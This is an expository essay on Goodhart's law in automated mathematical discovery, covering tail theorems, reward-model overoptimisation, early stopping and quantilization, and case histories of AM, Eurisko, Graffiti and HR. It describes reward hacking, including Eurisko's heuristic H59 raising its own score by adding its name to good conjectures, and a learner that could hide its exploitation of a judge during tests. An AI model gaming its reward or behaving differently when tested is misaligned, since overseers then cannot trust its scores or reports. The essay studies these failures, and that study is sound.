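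Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a stricter standard, counting a failure as adversarial only if the model actively manipulates the proxy. They optimised language models against a reward model, a learned stand-in for human preferences, and thought these models were too weak to manipulate it in this way. By this standard, a conjecturer that drifts towards flattering phrases because training happened to reinforce them is not an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant take a position in between, arguing that any sufficiently rich search space contains some elements that carry out adversarial strategies, so a powerful search can find one even if nobody intended it.

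Suppose the designers discover that the judge overrates a certain phrase, and they correct the error. A conjecturer that no longer learns will keep using the phrase at the same rate, so the repair will last. One that is still training will stop being rewarded for the phrase and shift to something else the judge overrates. This is a good reason to plan for a conjecturer in training as one would for an adversary, even if it has no representation of the judge. A conjecturer that did understand its situation would be worse, because it could avoid exploiting the judge's errors during tests.

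### A noisy score still rewards selection

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let M = G + noise, where G and the noise are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. G is then a result's interest relative to the average candidate. Suppose a result has a score of M. Since G and the noise have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so their expected values given M are equal. They add up to M, which gives

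E[G given M] = M / 2.

The variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the highest score among 10 candidates averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. The winner's expected interest is half of this, 1.09. The same calculation works for larger searches.

| Candidates | Average M of the winner | Average G of the winner | Average G if the program could select on G itself |
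|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The score overstates how interesting the winner is by a factor of two at every level, and the winner falls well short of the best result available. But the winner from a million candidates is still far more interesting than the winner from a thousand, so the program should search as widely as its computing resources allow.

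Gao and colleagues give a more general formula that allows the variances to differ. If G and the noise both have mean 0, the expected goal is M multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)). More noise makes the multiplier smaller but never negative, so in this model a higher score always means a higher expected goal.

The formula also shows how to reduce the damage when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose Var(G) is 1 and a single rating from a judge has a noise variance of 3. Theorem A has one rating, 4 above average. Theorem B has fifteen independent ratings with a mean 2.4 above average, and averaging them cuts the noise variance to 0.2. The expected interest of A is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and that of B is 2.4 × 1/1.2 = 2, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. Demski and Garrabrant recommend corrections of this type in principle, but note that they often require too much computation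 and depend on a correct description of the errors.

### A rare flaw reverses the result

A small change to the model makes selection harmful. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a flaw with M = 10 and G = 0, such as an exhaustive computation with an enormous proof. The other candidates still follow the noisy model. Fewer than one in a trillion of these ordinary candidates reach a score of 10, so a search that finds any flaws will select one.

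The chance that n candidates include no flaw is 0.999ⁿ. The overall expected G is this chance times the winner's expected G in a search without flaws. For 100 candidates, that is 0.905 × 1.77 = 1.60.

| Candidates | Chance of no flaw | Expected G without flaws | Expected G overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2.72 | about 0 |

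The numbers are invented, so only the shape of the result matters. The expected interest peaks at about 1.61 with roughly 130 candidates, then falls to about 0 with 10,000. At that point the program does no better than picking a result at random, since the average G is also 0. If flawed results were worse than the average result, perhaps because they waste readers' time or clutter the library, the program would do worse than random choice.

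Ordinary checks would probably miss this problem. The flaws lower the correlation between M and G over all candidates only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a researcher who rated 100 random candidates would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one flaw.

How high the flaws score matters as much as how common they are. If they scored 3 instead of 10, a flaw would be the top result in at most about 2% of searches, however many candidates there were. A small search would rarely contain a flaw, and in a large one some ordinary result would outscore it. A proxy can therefore still work despite many moderately overrated results. Harm comes from errors that score high enough to win even in large searches, which is why mathematical work on Goodhart's law concentrates on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

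### What the tail theorems establish

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the error, which is positive when the proxy overrates a result. They keep the top fraction α of candidates by M and study how the correlation between M and G among those candidates changes as α shrinks towards zero. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to zero, and a strong one if it becomes negative. Except in one worst-case theorem, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

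Their findings are easier to follow by comparing a worthless result, with G = 0, to an excellent one, with G = 1. To score above a threshold m, the worthless result needs an error of more than m, while the excellent one needs an error of more than m − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the excellent result is to pass, for three illustrative kinds of error.

| Threshold m | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error, density proportional to x^(−3.5) |
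|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

With a normal error, raising the threshold favours the excellent result more and more, because large errors become rare so quickly that needing one extra unit of error makes passing much less likely. With an exponential error, the advantage stays the same as the threshold rises. With a power-law error, which has a much thicker tail, the advantage disappears. Errors above 100 are rare, but errors above 101 are nearly as common, so one extra unit of real interest hardly affects the chance of passing.

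El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems follow this pattern. When G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stronger selection raises the expected goal until it reaches a plateau. Their formula gives a plateau of about 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 1, compared with 0.50 without selection. With a power-law error, the expected goal first rises, then falls back to its unselected mean. As it falls, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates can approach −1/2, even if the error is very small overall.

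When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the goal does, M becomes an excellent guide at the top, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme G. If the error does, M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates once selection is strong enough. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the overall correlation is above 0.9999, and the reversal begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

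For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit: if the overall correlation is ρ, a program should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, it could narrow the candidates only to the top half or so, and with 0.99, to the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which almost no measure of something as vague as interest could reach. But in the noisy model, where the correlation is only 0.71, keeping just one candidate in a million still helps. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a program can safely select.

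Their worst case drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, G. The error still averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere. But the error has a slightly thicker tail when G is lower. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the scores above it come from the worst results, and the expected value of G among those selected falls without limit.

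Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine this kind of dependence more closely. They describe the model as G = M + ξ, which would make a positive ξ an underrating, but their theorems and proofs use M = G + ξ, as in the earlier paper. They also define the outcomes mainly by the goal's expected value. In the benign form, the correlation among top scorers vanishes but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The two papers therefore use the labels differently. A goal that rises and then returns to its mean is an example of the strong law in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper, but only of the weak form under the newer definitions.

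The first theorem concerns a goal and an error that are jointly normal and possibly correlated. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. For a high threshold m,

E[G given M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is m/2, which agrees with the noisy model. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal grows without limit whenever a is greater than b. The numerator of the formula, a + c, is the covariance of M and G, so when the variables are jointly normal, stronger selection on the proxy can lower the goal only if the two were negatively correlated from the start.

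In this benign case, the top millionth of candidates by score are still far more interesting on average than candidates in general, even though score and interest are almost uncorrelated within that group. The correlation vanishes because their scores are nearly equal, so differences in score explain little of the remaining variation in interest.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and the results with the lowest G have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. If the threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the approximate formula gives an expected goal of 0.01 for a density that falls as x^(−3) and 0.0001 for one that falls as x^(−5). This happens because, when the tail is thinner, an error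 of a given size occurs only in results with an even lower G. The example is artificial, but it shows that thinner tails are not always safer.

Large errors in mathematical proxies probably depend on the goal in some such way, since routine computations can have extreme proof/statement ratios. The theorems that assume independence may therefore make this ratio look like a better proxy than it is.

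### How general is the law?

The noisy model supports a serious objection to the popular form of Goodhart's law. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, tries to build a simple model in which optimising something close to the goal gives worse results than not optimising at all, and finds this surprisingly difficult. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximising the proxy is still the best policy. The essay concludes that there is no Goodhart effect without much more substantial assumptions.

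It proposes assuming a trade-off. In the Soviet nail factory, the value of the output depended on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying another machine increased the number of nails without changing their size or strength, so the number was a good guide to how many machines to buy. It was a poor guide to the choice of mould, because a smaller mould produced more nails by making each one smaller.

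A trade-off alone does not make optimising a proxy harmful. In a factory whose moulds are absurdly large, smaller moulds improve both the number of nails and their usefulness. The essay argues that real systems rarely start in such a state, since people usually make the improvements that nobody objects to. These systems tend to end up at a Pareto optimum, where improving one quality means giving up some of another. Optimising a proxy from there must harm something that the proxy leaves out. It may help overall at first, if the quality it measures was in short supply, but enough pressure will eventually do more harm than good.

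Readers of the essay worked out a geometric version. Suppose the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the only possible states are the points with x² + y² ≤ 2. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, a program can increase x to 1 without changing y, which raises the goal from 1 to 2, its highest possible value. That point is on the edge of the circle, so any further increase in x requires a smaller y. When x reaches its maximum of about 1.41, y is 0 and the goal has fallen to about 1.41. In a discovery program, x might stand for the difficulty of a theorem and y for its connection with other mathematics.

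This suggests that the same proxy could be useful in one program and harmful in another. A program that generates statements almost at random is far from any trade-off, so a crude score that removes repetition and trivialities will probably improve its output in every respect. Fewer such improvements remain once designers have tuned a program for years, and increasing the weight of one score is then more likely to worsen something the score does not measure.

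*The reverse Goodhart problem*, another online essay, argues against the idea that harm is the normal outcome. By definition, maximising a proxy achieves less of the goal than maximising the goal itself. The claim that maximising the proxy eventually reduces the goal is much stronger, and the essay shows that it can't hold for all pairs of proxy and goal. Take any proxy M and goal G for which it does hold, and define another goal G′ = 2M − G. In familiar cases, where M and G are about equal, G′ is about equal to both. Where G is lower than M, G′ is higher than M by the same amount, so if M is 10 and G is 4, G′ is 16. For every goal that is harmed by maximising the proxy, there is therefore another that increases by more than the proxy does.

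Commenters replied that there is a reason to expect G′ to keep rising with M in unfamiliar territory, since its definition contains M, but there may be no such reason for G. One commenter restated the law: two quantities should be presumed unrelated unless there is a specific reason for a connection, and a correlation in ordinary cases is not such a reason for extraordinary ones. A powerful optimiser moves beyond the ordinary cases, so by default the goal drifts back to its average. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons stay closely related over an enormous range because physics connects them. The essayist answered that people then need to explain what it is about their goals that makes them expect harm.

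For mathematical proxies, we have part of that explanation. The infinite families of dull theorems with ever higher proof/statement ratios are specific evidence of harm, and the existence of an abstract goal such as G′ does not weaken that evidence. But the objection does weaken sweeping claims. A lemma's value might grow faster than the number of proofs that use it, for example if a lemma that works in ten fields leads mathematicians to see a connection between them. Selecting for the number of uses would then work better than the score indicates, as long as the program could not manufacture the uses.

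### Over-optimisation and early stopping

Experiments in machine learning have tested how often the rise and fall occurs in practice. These tests are hard to run because nobody can measure the true goal often enough. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Each smaller model then served as the proxy.

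They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward for changing the language model itself. In both, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score through a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling they found

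gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The formula describes a slow decline. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with n, a gold score that peaked at 100 answers would lose all its gains only at about 5 million. In the flaw model, the gains vanish between about 100 and 10,000 candidates. A designer who expected the slow decline but had the flawed proxy would notice the loss too late.

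Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to noise. They attribute the later fall in the gold score mainly to unfamiliar answers, since simple noise cannot cause a fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the fall. The team also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, having people label fresh answers at intervals and training a new proxy each time would reduce the loss from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from noise. Mathematicians could similarly rate a discovery program's latest output to train new proxies, although Gao and colleagues did not test the idea even for language models.

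In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated a wider range of small worlds, including grids, trees and randomly connected networks, in which they could calculate both the true and proxy rewards exactly. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This is evidence that the effect is common but not universal. The percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it doesn't carry over to mathematics.

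Their explanation resembles the example of the circle. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates show how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in its own direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When the agent hits a face, it has to slide along that face, and moving in this new direction may reduce the true reward. The same can happen at each later face, where the agent has to turn again.

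This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two directions is at most θ. They can track how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of change in its behaviour, and stop once this rate drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. Beyond this point, the agent would begin to do worse on at least one goal consistent with what the designers know. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in the true reward, and it did so in every experiment.

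Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because the rule guards against every possible goal within the angle, and continuing would have increased the reward under most of them. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designers underestimate the angle. Nobody has an upper bound on the angle for any proxy of mathematical interest. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, which for a discovery program would mean asking mathematicians to rate much of its output.

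A common alternative is to penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model affected the gold score much as stopping early did. However, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that, if the proxy reward has a thick tail, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. A model can then stay close to its original behaviour almost all the time and get its high proxy reward from very rare outputs that the proxy greatly overrates.

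Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, a method that limits selection itself. The program draws candidates from a source that its designers trust on average, then picks one at random from the top fraction f by score instead of taking the best. If the source's average error is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. In the flaw model, picking at random from the top 1% gives a flaw one time in ten and an expected G of about 1.72, however many candidates there are. This is slightly better than the 1.61 from taking the best of the ideal number of candidates. But narrowing the selection to the top 0.1% would give almost nothing except flaws. Demski and Garrabrant warn that tightening the selection appears to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

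Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw the most pessimistic conclusion from the tail theorems. They argue that the strong form of the law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because the gap between a proxy and what its designers intended is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems. Their claim about the breaking point is convincing for discovery programs too. Their claim about the default is less convincing, because the theorems establish what follows from a given pair of tails, but not which tails are typical. Maier and colleagues worry about an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, whereas a mathematician whose program starts to produce rubbish can usually discard the output and select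 less hard.

### What one would need to know about interestingness

Researchers would need to know how unevenly interest is distributed among theorems to tell which case applies to a discovery program. If a few theorems matter thousands of times more than a good one, the goal has a thick tail of its own, and an extreme score is more likely to be deserved. If no theorem matters much more than a good one, the goal is closer to the bounded case, in which a thick-tailed error eventually determines the highest scores as selection gets stronger. The history of mathematics seems to fit the first description, but a particular program's candidates may include no theorem that important.

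They would also need to know how high a dull result can score, and whether the largest errors belong to the dullest results. For a formula, they can answer part of this on paper by looking for infinite families of dull results. For a judge that rates results from 0 to 9, the error cannot have a thick tail because the scale ends at 9, but dull results can still reach the top score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 earns a 9 on merit and one in 100 gets it through flattering wording. Then only 1 in 11 of the top-rated results deserves its rating, and a longer search will not change that proportion.

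A third unknown is whether the relation between score and interest still holds when a program produces the results. We can't learn this from ratings of Mathlib theorems, because people wrote that library. Mathematicians would have to rate the program's own output, and rate it again after each round of training.

Rating a random sample would be an inefficient way to find flaws. If one candidate in 1,000 had a flaw, researchers would have to rate about 3,000 random candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they instead rated the ten highest-scoring candidates from a search of 10,000, most or all of the ten would usually be flaws. Repeating this with searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates would show roughly where the proxy stops being useful, and would take only a few dozen ratings.

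## Case reports from early discovery programs

The people who built the early discovery programs mostly ran them, watched, and reported what they saw. One well-documented case is enough to show that a score for interestingness can fail, and how. But these reports are a poor guide to how often such scores fail, since the builders chose which runs to describe. The reports also seldom show what a program would have done on its own, because the builders often stepped in when a run went wrong.

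### AM and its route to the primes

Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. His program, AM, began with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and 243 heuristics that Lenat had written by hand. Each heuristic had the form "if this condition holds, take this action". AM proposed concepts and conjectures but did not prove anything.

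AM kept a list of tasks, such as "find examples of primes" or "generalise equality", and always worked on the one with the highest rating. A task consisted of an action, a concept, and the part of the concept's record that the action would change, such as its definition or its list of examples. Each of these had a number called its worth, and the rating was

R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the part + 0.5 × worth of the concept).

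R was the square root of the sum of the squared strengths of the reasons for doing the task. Two reasons with strengths 0.3 and 0.4 give an R of 0.5, and a third with strength 0.5 raises it to 0.71. Each new reason therefore raised the task's rating. A heuristic could not move a task up the list by proposing it again for an old reason, because repeated reasons did not count.

Other heuristics adjusted the worth of concepts. For instance, a concept gained worth if AM reached it by more than one route, or if it had some examples but not many. These heuristics are proxies like the proof/statement ratio, but AM used dozens of them at once.

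AM's route to the primes began with equality. The program found that two randomly chosen lists were almost never equal, so it looked for a weaker relation and found "has the same length". Replacing every item in a list with the same symbol then gave one standard list for each length, which could serve as a whole number. Operations on lists became addition and multiplication. AM reached multiplication in several ways, so multiplication's worth rating rose, and a heuristic led AM to study the inverse operation, which splits a number into factors.

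Another of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. This led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. The same heuristic probably also kept AM away from concepts such as numbers with exactly fourteen divisors.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat warned against reading too much into AM's discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item several times, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic operations. A well-explored field supplies a program with good representations, which make discovery look easier than it is.

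### Why AM ran dry

AM's early success did not last. As Lenat explains, the program was really exploring short pieces of code in Lisp, the language he wrote it in. AM stored each concept as a Lisp function that tested whether an object was an example of that concept. For example, the function for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gave a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to the code for one useful concept often produced another.

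This stopped working as AM built new concepts on top of old ones. The definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to code that long rarely produced anything useful. AM also could not invent heuristics for the fields it had opened up, so it explored number theory with rules written for more elementary concepts.

Lenat and Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They treat representation as crucial to forming theories, and ask where the meaning of a program's discoveries resides. If AM's discoveries owed much to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, they are weak evidence that its worth ratings were any good.

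Suppose a score accepts 90% of useful concepts and 10% of useless ones. If half of all candidates are useful, 90% of those it accepts will be useful. If only one candidate in 500 is useful, the figure drops to about 2%. A program can therefore stop finding much of use while its proxy stays just as accurate, because fewer of its candidates are useful. Goodhart's law may have made this worse for AM, which was also applying its heuristics to unfamiliar concepts, but Lenat's account does not separate the two causes.

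In the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised how AM had been reported. They complained that much research in the field consisted of building impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They used AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its techniques remained somewhat obscure.

Lenat conceded many of the details. The thesis listed 243 heuristics, but he had merged some of them in the code, which contained about 150 rules, some very large. He also agreed that the passages his critics found obscure, which concerned writing and testing small Lisp programs, were central to how AM worked. He maintained that none of this code was specific to mathematics. The thesis was therefore least clear about the part of AM that, by Lenat's later account, best explained its success.

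Three years later, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it had shown interesting and novel behaviour, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. One useful study would have replaced the worth ratings with random numbers and left everything else unchanged. If AM had still found the primes about as quickly, that would have shown that the ratings contributed little to the discovery.

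### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to supply what AM lacked. It treated heuristics as concepts, so it could study, modify and create them. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000 that depended on how useful it had been, including how much computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been successful.

In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand over 500 hours, and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed these ratings. He reports no such check on the other 800, so Eurisko's scoring may have rejected good concepts. Eurisko also found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, which Lenat thought might be because mathematicians had explored these fields so thoroughly.

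Eurisko's record-keeping sometimes caught bad heuristics. In one case, Eurisko tried to generalise a successful heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or" in the quick test for whether it might be relevant. The new version passed this test far more often, but a fuller test found it relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko compared the two records and deleted the new version. A program that counted only the quick test would have rated the new version above the original.

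Eurisko's record-keeping failed with H59, one of the first heuristics it created. H59's worth soon reached 999, and at first Lenat could not see what made it so good. He eventually found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat does not mention H59 removing other heuristics from the list, though retellings often describe it as stealing their discoveries.

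If an ordinary heuristic proposes 100 conjectures and 20 turn out to be good, its success rate is 20%. H59 waited until Eurisko had rated a conjecture and put its name on only the good ones, so its success rate was 100%, which no heuristic that did real work could match.

H59 is best described as a case of causal Goodhart. Useful heuristics are normally listed as discoverers because they make discoveries, but H59 produced its entry without making a discovery. It also meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a cobra effect, which they class as adversarial, because Eurisko created the conflict by rewarding heuristics for their records. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 represented its own situation or had a plan. Eurisko generated heuristics largely by editing existing ones, and H59 happened to raise its own score.

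Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small part of the program into protected code that the rest could not modify. This blocked H59's method but did not make worth a better measure of usefulness. A heuristic could still receive a high worth by producing conjectures that Eurisko overrated.

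Eurisko's most famous success, in a science-fiction war game, illustrates how the same score can be both accurate and misleading. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, kept the winners and looked for rules that explained their success. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982.

One of Eurisko's tricks exploited the rule for crew injuries. A hit reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The simulation was an excellent guide to winning the tournament, but it failed as a guide to real naval design, which Lenat was not attempting. This was extremal Goodhart, because the search had found ships that the game's designers had not foreseen.

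Lenat says openly that he reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleting heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the game, so he made roughly a hundred rounds of corrections. The worth values therefore partly reflected his own judgments, and nobody knows how many heuristics like H59 would have gained high values without him. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%.

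### Graffiti and the removal of redundant conjectures

Graffiti, which the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz described in 1988, made conjectures about graphs without directly scoring how interesting each conjecture was. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Each conjecture was an inequality between invariants, which are numbers that depend only on how the graph is connected. Graffiti checked its conjectures against a stored collection of graphs and discarded any conjecture that added nothing to earlier ones.

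The best-known form of the filter, which Fajtlowicz called the Dalmatian heuristic, accepts a new upper bound on an invariant only if it holds for every stored graph and is lower than all the program's existing bounds for at least one of those graphs. The program then drops any old bound that is no longer the best for any stored graph.

The following example applies the rule to the independence number α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. In the example, n is the number of vertices, m the number of edges, δ the smallest number of edges at any vertex, and μ the largest number of edges that share no vertices.

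| Graph | α | n − 1 | n − δ | n − μ | n/δ | m/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four vertices, all joined to each other | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Star with four points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ring of six | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring of five | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two groups of three, each vertex joined to the whole of the other group | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the program has stored only the first four graphs and considers the bounds from left to right. It accepts α ≤ n − 1 because it has no better bound yet. It then accepts α ≤ n − δ, which is lower for the first graph, and drops n − 1, which is never lower than n − δ when every vertex has an edge. It accepts α ≤ n − μ because that bound is lower than n − δ for the ring of six.

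The program accepts the next bound, α ≤ n/δ, because of the ring of five, but the bound is false. In the last graph, α is 3 and n/δ is 2. Once somebody adds this graph to the collection, the program discards the bound and can then accept α ≤ m/δ, which is true for every graph without isolated vertices. The α vertices in a largest independent set each have at least δ edges, and no two of them share an edge, so α × δ is at most m.

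After accepting m/δ, the program drops n − μ as redundant, because m/δ is never higher than n − μ for these five graphs. That is a mistake, because for a path of four vertices n − μ is 2 and both n − δ and m/δ are 3. The filter checks redundancy only on the stored graphs, so a good theorem may disappear until somebody adds a graph that shows it isn't redundant.

The rule is very good at preventing floods of similar results. Every bound the program keeps must be the best one for some stored graph, so with five graphs it can hold at most five upper bounds on α. The rule also rejects weakened versions of known bounds and averages of known bounds, since an average is never lower than the lowest bound. A comparable filter in number theory would reject "numbers with five divisors are squares" once the program knew that all numbers with an odd number of divisors are squares.

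But a bound can pass the filter without being interesting. It needs to be better for only one graph, by any amount, so a complicated formula that happens to fit one peculiar graph qualifies. Rounding m/δ down to a whole number gives 2 for the ring of five, which counts as an improvement, so the rounded bound replaces the original even though it adds only the fact that α is a whole number.

People did the rest of the selection after Graffiti's filter. Fajtlowicz circulated the program's conjectures among graph theorists, who looked for proofs and counterexamples. One conjecture stated that the average distance between the vertices of a connected graph is never greater than its independence number, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. An expert's choice to work on a conjecture is better evidence that it is interesting than the fact that it passed the filter. However, this record covers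 only successes, so it does not show what share of Graffiti's output the experts ignored.

### HR and the choice of weights

HR, which builds new concepts with production rules, returned to explicit scores. Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh discuss these scores in *On the Notion of Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000), which compares HR with AM, Graffiti and two other programs. HR stored the examples of each concept in a table and calculated its measures from that table and the search history.

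The table below gives simple versions of five measures and applies them to the primes and to numbers with exactly fourteen divisors. The database contains the numbers from 1 to 200, which include 46 primes and one number with fourteen divisors, 192. The productivity values are invented, since they depend on how the search proceeds.

| Measure | Formula | Primes | Exactly 14 divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
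| Applicability | numbers that are examples / all numbers in the database | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| Parsimony | 1 / entries in the table of examples | 0.02 | 1 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 / concepts used in the construction, including this one | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Novelty | 1 / concepts that sort the numbers into the same groups | 0.5 | 1 |
| Productivity | steps that gave a new concept / steps that used this concept | 0.75 | 0.25 |
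| Average | equal weights | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The primes and the numbers with fourteen divisors each take three steps to define: "divides", "number of divisors" and the choice of a value. The primes get only 0.5 for novelty because the program has also defined the non-primes, which split the numbers into the same two groups. With equal weights, the numbers with fourteen divisors score much higher overall than the primes. They would still score higher if productivity were 1 for the primes and 0 for the numbers with fourteen divisors.

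The main cause is parsimony, which gives the highest score to a concept with a single example. This makes sense for keeping tables small, but it works against applicability. For any property of whole numbers, applicability multiplied by parsimony equals 1 divided by the size of the database, so raising one always lowers the other.

HR combined its measures in a weighted sum, and Colton, Bundy and Walsh left the choice of weights to the user. New weights can correct a particular ranking but give a high score to a different kind of dull concept. In the example, a user could rank the primes above the numbers with fourteen divisors by making applicability count seven times as much as each of the other measures. The primes would then score 3.2 and the numbers with fourteen divisors at most 2.6, but the numbers that do *not* have exactly fourteen divisors would score at least 7.7, because 199 of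 the 200 numbers in the database qualify.

User-set weights also make HR's results harder to interpret. If a user adjusts the weights until familiar concepts rank highest, the score partly reflects what the user already knew. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) describe the measures in AM and HR as hard-coded and use hard-coded measures as baselines for a measure learned by a program.

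HR's best-known invention shows the limits of its novelty measure. The program combined "number of divisors" with "divides" to define numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors. The sequence begins 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24; for example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton called them refactorable numbers and found that they were missing from the *Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*. One of their attractive properties is that every odd refactorable number is a square, because its number of divisors divides an odd number and is therefore odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

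It later turned out that the mathematicians Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined the same numbers in 1990 as "tau numbers". HR's novelty measure could not have detected this, because it compares a concept only with others in the program's own database.

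## Proxies compared with what mathematicians single out

Most of the evidence about AM, Eurisko and HR comes from the people who built them. Choices that mathematicians made with no discovery program in mind give a more independent test of a proxy. In a study dated November 2026, Gangloff collected thousands of such choices and measured how well various scores predict them.

### Three records of choice

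Gangloff used 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out auxiliary ones such as those Lean generates automatically. He then found three kinds of record suggesting that somebody had treated a theorem as more important than its neighbours.

| Record | A theorem counts if | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | the documentation of its file lists it among the main results | 3,205 |
| Curated lists | one of four lists links to it, such as the "100 theorems" used to compare proof assistants | 414 |
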